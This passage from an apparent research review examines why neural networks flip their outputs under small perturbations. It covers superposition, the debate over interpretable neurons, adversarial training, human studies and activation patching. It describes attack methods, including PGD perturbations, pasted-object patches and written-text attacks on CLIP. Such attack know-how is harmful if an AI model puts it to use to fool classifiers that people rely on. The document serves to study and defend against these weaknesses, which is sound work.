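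As the bottleneck widened, the average overlap fell by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, and it fell as a share of clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue against the explanation that compressed networks are fragile simply because they have less capacity, since the added width improved accuracy on blurred and noisy images but did little against attacks. The same figures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that overlap in the last layer causes most of the brittleness. Something else must have kept the widest networks about as vulnerable, whether interference in earlier layers or one of the other causes.

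A bottleneck can also form unintentionally. In a transformer with 384-dimensional activations, increasing weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that carried most of the variation from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Standard settings meant to prevent overfitting may therefore increase interference.

Separately trained networks mostly arranged the CIFAR-10 classes alike, with cat near dog. This similarity seems to come from the same classes being hard for each network to distinguish, because it disappeared when training started from a network pretrained on millions of images. The resulting networks made almost no errors, and their ten classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. If this explanation is right, shared interference between classes should account for less transfer of adversarial examples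 among very accurate networks.

The toy experiments support Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, at least when the attacker can adjust every feature. But it isn't necessary. Tanay and Griffin's two-class linear classifiers had adversarial examples, even though such a classifier has a single readout direction and so no other class to interfere with it. It is still unclear how much of the brittleness of real networks interference explains, but the flat row in the table suggests that it may explain rather little in the last layer.

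### The dispute over legible neurons

Superposition became popular as an explanation for why many neurons, the hidden units in a network, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to help represent several features.

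In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to understand than this suggests. Cammarata, who had helped gather the original evidence, withdrew some of it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The best-known example seemed to show a network storing a "car" feature among unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The example came from InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

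In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", and this mixture looks random to anyone who hasn't watched it develop.

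More systematic studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or word-piece) to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

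In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the computation rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had earlier found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

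*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published within weeks, measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured the fewest neurons the model can keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models (those that don't use mixture-of-experts).

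The reply shows that Tigges and colleagues' 92.2% figure doesn't carry over to models in general. In their own model, the share of neurons that had to stay active rose from about 8% to 12% or 18%, depending on the method, when inneratom-ai included a sub-network that processes every token. Still, a large model may need more neurons per token because it does more with each token. Cammarata claims that each neuron has a clear job, which the count doesn't measure.

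### Legible neurons and overlapping directions

The interference interpretation requires feature directions to overlap, but neither side of this dispute measured that overlap. A network's feature directions can overlap or be perpendicular whether or not its individual neurons are easy to interpret.

Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, with the first neuron holding the sum of the features and the second holding their difference. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the two feature directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines superposition by the feature directions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) gives this case and two others in which neurons are polysemantic without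 superposition.

The opposite case is the one that matters for the 2026 results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron in a transformer adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer has 12 layers with 1,536 neurons each, and all 18,432 neurons write to a stream of 384 numbers. Even if every neuron had only one job, the vectors they write couldn't all be perpendicular. Some of this overlap must be harmless, since neurons with related jobs may well write in similar directions. But there could still be a lot of interference between neurons with unrelated jobs.

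In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for space is greatest, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's observations and the interference reading are both true of the same model.

Cammarata's findings count somewhat against the interference reading. If a network that runs short of space merges related things into broader categories, it ends up with fewer features, and the crowding that causes interference may never develop. The output layer can't merge categories this way, because the task fixes the number of answers. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has to compute 1,000 logits from 512 activations, however cleanly its neurons represent features. Overlap is therefore certain in its output layer, but widening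 the bottleneck there did little for robustness. Interference might do more damage in the earlier layers, but the evidence there is still mostly indirect.

The derivation of the interference term is also least secure in the earlier layers, because it assumes that a feature keeps its meaning at any strength and that features combine by addition. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports exceptions to both assumptions in language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but steered the model towards an unrelated one when added together. These vectors were found by search, so they don't show how often ordinary activations behave this way. However, adversarial perturbations are also found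 by search and could exploit the same non-linear behaviour, which a formula based only on overlaps would miss.

Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the original InceptionV1 with tiny changes to its input. Attacking both the original and the redesigned version under the same limits would show whether making neurons easier to interpret also makes the network more robust. If the redesigned version were just as brittle, neurons that mix features would be unlikely to be the cause. Interference could still explain the brittleness, but only if the redesigned network's feature directions still overlapped, which researchers would have to measure.

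## Comparisons with robust networks and with human observers

Training can make a network much less brittle. Researchers can then compare a robust network with an ordinary one of the same design, and compare both with people, to find out what the ordinary network's flipped predictions depended on.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has changed every image as damagingly as a limit $\varepsilon$ allows. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write this goal as a minimum over the weights $\theta$ of a maximum over the perturbations $\delta$:

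$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

In each training step, PGD first attacks the current batch of images to approximate the maximum loss, and an ordinary update then changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack has to start again at every step because each update changes the network's weak spots. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), training with ten PGD steps per update takes about nine times as much compute as usual.

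The formula depends on human vision only through the limit $\varepsilon$, which people choose to be small enough not to affect their own answers. It was therefore surprising that robust networks are easier for people to interpret.

### Recognisable gradients and representations

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would affect the loss most. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the edges and outlines of the object for robust ones, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. They also used PGD to make perturbations far larger than the limit used in training. The images that fooled ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the original, while those that fooled robust networks often looked like members of another class.

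Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the activations in the last layer before the logits, which they call the representation $R(x)$. They took two unrelated photographs and changed the first until its representation matched that of the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result still looked like the first photograph, even though its representation was nearly the same as the second's, whereas with a robust ResNet-50 it resembled the second photograph. (Ilyas and colleagues used this procedure to make their robustified training set.) The robust network's result also resembled the second photograph when the search started from random noise, and when the second photograph belonged to a class the network had never trained on.

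Adversarial training only requires the network to give the same answer within a small distance of each training image, so this result might have been a trivial effect of that local stability. To check, Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the first photograph could change. The robust network's representation came close to the target only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training. Training had evidently also changed what the representation responds to far from the training images.

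Single activations also became easier to interpret. Changing an image to maximise one activation of a robust network produced the same recognisable concept from many starting images. In ordinary networks, the same procedure mostly produced patterns that meant nothing to people. Gorton and Lewis suggest that robust networks are easier to interpret because they use less superposition, though the evidence for that in real networks is indirect.

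### Why the gradients become recognisable

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the change using the surface of natural images, the manifold that Shamir and colleagues' dimpled model also relies on. Let $P$ project a gradient onto the directions that stay on the surface. The share of the gradient that points off the surface is

$$\rho = \frac{\|\nabla f - P\,\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

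If $\rho$ is near 0, following the gradient changes an image in the ways that natural images differ, so the change should look meaningful, whereas a change with $\rho$ near 1 should look like noise. If the surface has 100 dimensions in a space of 3,072 pixel values, a gradient with no preferred direction would have a $\rho$ of about 0.97. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, $\rho$ also equals the share of the network's response that comes from the off-surface part of the noise. A network's gradients therefore lie along the surface exactly when the network is comparatively insensitive to off-surface changes.

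Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in all directions equally, so it isn't obvious why it should remove off-surface sensitivity first. The proposed explanation is that a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, but sensitivity off the surface doesn't help. Training can therefore reduce off-surface sensitivity without the increase in ordinary loss that comes from reducing sensitivity along the surface.

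They tested this on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods and many strengths of robust training. An autoencoder estimated the surface. As the training became stronger, the networks went through three stages:

- Weakly robust networks were accurate, but responded more to random changes off the surface than along it. The dimpled model predicts this for ordinary networks.
- At intermediate strengths, the response to off-surface changes had fallen below the response to changes along the surface, which had hardly moved. Accuracy held up, and the gradients were most recognisable.
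- Excessively robust networks had also lost sensitivity along the surface. Their accuracy fell steeply and their gradients became less recognisable again.

The explanation fits these results well, but Srinivas and colleagues don't prove that robust training must behave this way. They also measured how recognisable the gradients were by comparing each one with the direction in which a diffusion model would make the image more typical, not by asking people. They used AlexNet's activations to judge the similarity.

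### Useless patterns and invisible ones

The noisy gradients of ordinary networks don't imply that these networks rely on meaningless patterns, as an artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues shows. Each example has one strong input, either +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak inputs, say 10,000, each averaging 0.03 in the positive class and −0.03 in the negative class, with noise of standard deviation 1.

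Nobody could tell the classes apart from one weak input. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time. The classifier's gradient is spread evenly over these inputs, each of which looks like noise. An attacker who shifts every weak input by 0.06 reverses the pattern and cuts this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

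No classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high accuracy under attack in this task, even with unlimited data. After the attack, an example whose strong input is correct looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong input is wrong, so a classifier that gets the ordinary example right must get the attacked one wrong. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy fails on at most a fifth of the 5% of examples whose strong input is wrong. Under attack, it can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the other 95%, which is 19% of all examples.

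The retraining experiments showed that real perturbations contain patterns that help to classify new photographs, so part of what looks like noise in an ordinary network's gradient is useful information that people can't see. The results of Srinivas and colleagues suggest that another part is useless. Images don't vary off the surface, so responding to off-surface changes can't help to classify them, and moderate robust training removed much of that response with little loss of accuracy. We can't say how large each part is, because an autoencoder that compresses images may discard faint but useful patterns, which would then count as off the surface.

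### What robustness costs

If adversarial training removed nothing useful, robust networks would be as accurate as ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with published results for ordinary networks. The last column below gives the average loss of accuracy on clean images, counting only robust networks that Bunzel matched to an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture. The other columns describe the most robust network on each benchmark.

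| Benchmark and limit | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 |

These were the highest scores on the leaderboard in July 2026, but its newest entry dates from 2024, so newer methods that aren't listed may have scored higher. The losses in ordinary accuracy are also approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from papers and model collections with different training recipes.

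The feature reading predicts the drop in ordinary accuracy seen in robust networks, because a network that gives up brittle but predictive patterns should make more mistakes. But the drop could also arise because a robust network has to give the right answer throughout a small region around every training image, which is harder to fit. Bubeck and Sellke's law suggests that smooth fits need far more parameters. A network that is too small or has too few examples could therefore lose accuracy without giving up any useful pattern. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training examples, and lowered it when there were many.

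### Attacks that change the correct answer

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas to the results. Using these formulas, they reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. But the formulas predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, no matter how large the network or how good the data. Even reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of that period.

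To find out why there should be a limit, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. The people's accuracy was about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack. If they labelled all the remaining test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if one of its four raters labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two labelled it correctly. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Over a quarter of the network's remaining flips may therefore not be errors, because the attack was supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged and did not. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.5%.

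Three raters from the research team are a weak basis for an estimate of human performance. They also mislabelled at least a tenth of the images before the attack, so some of the 727 were probably already unclear. The human figure depends on which network the attack was aimed at, so its close match with the predicted limit may be a coincidence.

### Perturbations from ordinary networks, shown to people

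People might share some of the weaknesses of ordinary networks without noticing it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this by showing people perturbed images very briefly. They designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs images as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, a visible change. Each of 38 people saw a picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by random patterns, and chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

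Visible noise could reduce accuracy just by making a picture harder to recognise, so the experiment had two controls. The first added the same perturbation upside down. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation for 22 of 35 people on pets, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on vegetables. The second used pictures of something else, such as an aeroplane, so both labels were wrong. People still chose the label the attack targeted more than half the time in all three groups.

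These results are good evidence that the perturbations contained something that looks like the target class to people who have little time to look. The effect was modest, though, and people with unlimited time generally gave the original answer. To explain this, Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections may make people more robust when they have time to use them, or that people may have weaknesses of their own that attacks on networks without such connections don't find. The experiment also provides little evidence about attacks on a single network, because fooling ten networks at once favours the patterns they share. In one example, the perturbation looked less like a dog as fewer networks were attacked.

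*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that smaller perturbations can bias human choices too.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict a network's mistakes. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling images", which are not slightly altered photographs but abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as objects. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Later experiments, also with 200 people each, made the task harder or used other images:

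| Task | People who agreed with the network more often than chance | Images with more agreement than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random label | 98% | 94% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Network's label among all 48 | 88% | 79% |
| Match a label to one of 8 images of coloured static | 81% | 100% |
| Say which other digit an altered digit resembles | 89% | 73% |

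The percentages look impressive partly because chance is easy to beat. Someone choosing among 48 labels only has to be right more than 2% of the time. The task with altered digits is the closest to an output flip, but people in that task had to name a digit other than the one they saw. Their answers show that they could find traces of the network's answer when told to look for them, but not that the alteration affected what they saw.

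*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020) found that agreement in these data was weak and varied a lot between people and between images. Dujmović and colleagues attribute most of the agreement to educated guesses. People can choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" because an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel, whatever other features the network responds to. In five new experiments, they varied the choice of images, the labels on offer, the attack and the network's training data. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection by pairing the network's first choice with its second, such as "bagel" with "pretzel", but people still had only two labels to choose from. When Dujmović and colleagues offered several labels that shared superficial features with the image, people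 seldom chose the network's.

### Perturbations from robust networks, shown to people

Perturbations computed with robust networks affect people much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small ones could change the category people reported and steer them to a chosen category, while perturbations computed with ordinary networks did not. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that people saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, more than ten times as long as in Elsayed and colleagues' study. It also reports that the perturbations had an L2 length of up to 30, while two typical photographs are about 130 apart, and that random perturbations of length 30 didn't affect people's answers.

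In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 30 means a typical change of 0.077 per pixel value, or about 20 brightness steps. This is about twelve times the change in Szegedy and colleagues' ostrich pictures, so the perturbations are "small" only in a relative sense. Gaziv and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on human sensitivity, because robust networks only approximate human vision and may miss other perturbations that would affect people.

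When a perturbation moves people towards the same class as the network, and random noise of the same size doesn't, the perturbation must contain real evidence for that class. An accident of one training run would be very unlikely to have this effect, which almost rules out the irregularity reading for such a perturbation. But if people who have time to look also change their answer, the correct answer has arguably changed. The network's flip is then reasonable and no longer an example of brittleness.

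A network and a person can give a perturbed image the same label for different reasons. A perturbation that changes the label from cat to dog might add a snout-like edge that people notice and a fine texture that they don't, and the network might depend mostly on the texture. Researchers would have to test the edge and the texture separately to find out. Disagreement doesn't show that a pattern is meaningless, since the networks in the retraining experiments learned useful rules from perturbations that people can't interpret.

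### Where robust networks and people still differ

Experiments with perturbations test whether people respond to the changes that affect a network, but not whether the network ignores changes that people notice, which is called excessive invariance. Engstrom and colleagues' pairs of photographs are an example of this invariance, since they look different but have nearly the same representation in an ordinary network. In 2023, Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott studied it using model metamers, which are synthesised images and sounds that produce nearly the same activations in a network as natural ones do. They tested whether people could recognise the metamers.

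*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that how well people recognised one network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks did, so a metamer that people couldn't recognise was usually unrecognisable to other networks too. This suggests that much of what a network wrongly ignores is specific to that network, whereas much of what PGD exploits is shared across networks.

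*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues from the results of Gaziv and colleagues that robust networks come close to seeing the same animals as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this kind of claim more strictly. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. They adjusted the generator's inputs instead of individual pixels, so all the pictures contained object-like shapes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

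The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

Part of this result follows from the design. For every picture, two networks give opposite answers, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. The experiment could still have found one network that agreed with people more often than the others did. In a simulation, a network with human-like categories scored about 86%, and none of the four networks came close to that.

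Seventeen other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't seem to share one alternative way of classifying the pictures. However, the pictures were chosen because robust networks disagree about them, so agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher.

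These pictures needn't be close to any natural photograph, so the disagreements don't violate the limits the networks were trained under. Adversarial training can make a network respond more like people do to images close to natural ones, while leaving its category boundaries elsewhere almost unconstrained. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte found that when a robust network disagreed with an ordinary one about digits or CIFAR-10 classes, people tended to agree with the robust network. But Reznik and colleagues found no sign that, among networks that are already robust, the more robust ones agreed better with people.

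## Tracing a flip through a network's internal parts

Comparing whole networks can show what kind of pattern a flip depends on, but not which part of a network turns that pattern into a different answer. To find that part, researchers run a network on two inputs and copy activations from one run into the other.

### Copying one run into another

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain activation patching with an example of factual recall. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To test whether a component helps to recall the city, researchers do the following:

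1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence.
2. Store the activations of the chosen component.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum sentence, but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component carried enough information to change the answer.

Grammar provides cleaner examples, because two inputs can differ in number and nothing else. "The key" should continue with "is" and "The keys" with "are", so whatever a patch carries between these two runs must depend on number. Let $D$ be the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". The share of the output difference that a patch restores is

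$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{key}}}{D_{\text{keys}} - D_{\text{key}}}.$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 for "The keys" and −4 for "The key". If copying one component from the plural run into the singular run raises $D$ to 1, then $R$ is 63% and the output flips to "are". If copying another component raises $D$ only to −1, then $R$ is 38% and the model still answers "is". A count of flips would miss the second component's contribution.

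A high share isn't always informative. At the start of the network, copying the activations at the noun's position replaces one word with the other, so it restores 100% in any model. Researchers want to know which later components pick up the noun's number and bring it to the position where the verb is due.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying from plural to singular tests whether a component can make the model produce "are", while copying from singular to plural tests whether the model can still produce "are" without the plural signal in that component. The second test can miss an important component because, as Makelov and colleagues mention, normally inactive components sometimes take over when another fails.

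### A small circuit for agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for the individual neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their benchmark has four sentence patterns, some with a second noun between the subject and the verb. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" takes "does", and "The athletes that the managers like" takes "do". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would answer "do" both times.

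Patching every neuron separately would be slow, so they estimated each neuron's contribution from a gradient. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one sentence of a pair and $a'$ on the other, its score is

$$(a - a')\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a},$$

where $D$ is now the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the subject's number and also affects the verb. For each pattern they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs, kept the top ones as a candidate circuit $C$, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

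The test sets every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measures how much of the behaviour survives. The formula for this faithfulness has the same form as $R$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{D_C - D_{\varnothing}}{D_M - D_{\varnothing}}.$$

Here $D_M$ is the average difference in the intact model, $D_C$ is the difference when only the circuit works normally, and $D_{\varnothing}$ is the difference when every neuron is set to its average. A second test sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the others alone. If the circuit is complete, the preference for the correct verb should then disappear.

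About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, though the count of 200 includes a neuron twice if it is used at two different words. These flips fit the mechanism reading well, since keeping the circuit preserves the behaviour and disabling the circuit removes it. However, the sentences follow only four templates. The attention layers, which move information between words, also worked normally throughout, so the neurons are only part of the route from noun to verb.

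These flips are also correct responses, and training rewards a network for building a mechanism that produces them. Training doesn't reward building a mechanism that produces errors, which may be why patching worked less reliably on the wrong mathematics answers that Han and colleagues studied.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a model combines two facts, for example to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as the state a city belongs to, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. So when changing the city in the question flips the answer, at least part of the effect passes through the neurons that represent the state, even though the question never names the state.

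### Designing an input that should flip the answer

Researchers use patching to explain flips they already know about, and if they try enough components, they may find one that works by luck. Predicting a new flip is a harder test. If a researcher can use what they find in a network's internals to design a new input that flips the output to the answer they expected, their explanation is unlikely to have been fitted to the result afterward.

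Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, collected the image classifier InceptionV1's activations on a million images, grouped similar ones and generated a picture of what each group responds to. This let them compare the groups that support two similar classes. One group favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" but also strongly supported "steam locomotive", and its picture looked round, shiny and metallic. The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Another group, which favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and to the red stitching on a baseball.

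These observations suggested which objects to paste into a photograph. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the network's label to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball". Adding a locomotive to snorkel pictures produced "scuba diver", and adding noodles to pictures of frying pans produced "wok".

They then tested ten such patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches flipped the output to the intended class in about 40% of images, or about half with the best corner and size chosen for each image. They also pasted in patches of random noise to check that the objects weren't just covering up evidence for the original class.

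With 1,000 classes, producing the intended one 40% of the time would be very unlikely without some insight into the network. But Carter and colleagues tested only one model, and not every comparison between classes suggested a patch that worked. They also note that patches made by optimisation work far more reliably, so their interpretation of the network explained only part of its weakness.

The examples also fit different explanations. Woks probably appeared with noodles more often than frying pans did in the training images, so that flip exploits a pattern in the data, which fits the feature reading. The locomotive flip is closer to interference, because a locomotive is not evidence of a scuba diver in any photograph, and the flip exploits a detector that serves two purposes.

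CLIP, an OpenAI model, scores how well captions fit an image. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) described neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears as an object or as text. One responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$". This suggested another attack, using writing in place of an object. The Decoder reports that adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod. Better-worded captions make such errors much rarer, so CLIP probably detects both the apple and the note, with the flip depending partly on which captions it has to choose from.

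Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, started from attacks instead of the network's internals. Ordinary perturbations look like noise, so they made patches with recognisable shapes by optimising the internal activations of an image generator. Patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network treats a bee with colourful balls as a fly, so they tested the idea by pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's classification changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

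Those two figures come from a favourable example. The researchers tried up to ten natural objects for most attacks and displayed the six images, out of 50, on which the chosen object worked best. The example shows that a person can learn enough from an attack to build a new one by hand, but it doesn't measure how often this succeeds.

In a broader physical test, Casper and colleagues printed the ten best of 100 generated patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The network's confidence in the target class averaged 31%, but varied widely. In their digital tests, pasting in a real picture of the target class produced an average confidence of 0.24%. The network therefore responds to something in the generated patches that is much more effective than an ordinary picture of the target.

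### Casper's case for features

Stephen Casper later argued more generally that adversarial examples are features and not bugs, though the detailed conclusion is milder, that they are mostly features but partly bugs. Casper regards three well-known findings as inconclusive because both sides can explain them: perturbations transfer, robust networks are easier to interpret, and adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. The strongest evidence is the retraining experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Nakkiran's perturbations prove that bugs exist too, but finding these perturbations took an extra term in the search, so Casper thinks they slightly favour the view that adversarial examples are usually features.

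A weaker argument comes from theory. Very wide networks behave approximately like a simpler method that depends only on the data and a fixed measure of similarity. Analysing that method reveals patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. The analysis doesn't examine any particular trained network, so a real network may not use those patterns.

Casper's treatment of superposition drew the most criticism. Casper argued that superposition should make deep, narrow networks more vulnerable than shallow, wide ones, because narrow layers have less room for features, but experiments had found the opposite. A commenter replied that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape. The commenter also thought that Elhage and colleagues' toy networks supported the view that adversarial examples are bugs,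 since superposition would explain why they are so common without making them meaningful.

Casper answered that a thin layer must hold more information per neuron if it represents as much about the image as a wide one. But a thin layer may not represent as much, because a deep network can spread its features over many layers. Casper had also objected that the toy evidence was only a correlation. Stevinson and colleagues later weakened this objection by varying the compression directly and finding that vulnerability changed with it.

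Casper had argued that rescaling the weights could inflate Elhage and colleagues' measure of superposition, but accepted a correction from another commenter. Such a rescaling would also change the loss in Elhage and colleagues' networks, and a second measure that ignores scale broadly agreed with the first.

A third suggested using probabilities instead of verdicts. This would have helped with the findings Casper set aside as inconclusive, since evidence that both sides can explain may still favour one of them.

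### Plateaus and sudden changes

Researchers can also blend two runs instead of replacing part of one with the other. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce at their last word after the first layer. They ran the rest of the network on a mixture and measured how far its final activations, $F$, moved from their original position:

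$$d(\alpha) = \left\|F(A) - F\big(A + \alpha(B - A)\big)\right\|_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". As Qwen2-0.5B moved from the first prompt to the second, its output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The preference between the two most likely next words, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve. A network that responded in proportion to the change would give a straight line instead. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts of these curves stable regions.

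They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jumps were steeper in larger models and generally became steeper with training. Networks with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so training creates these boundaries. They saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma.

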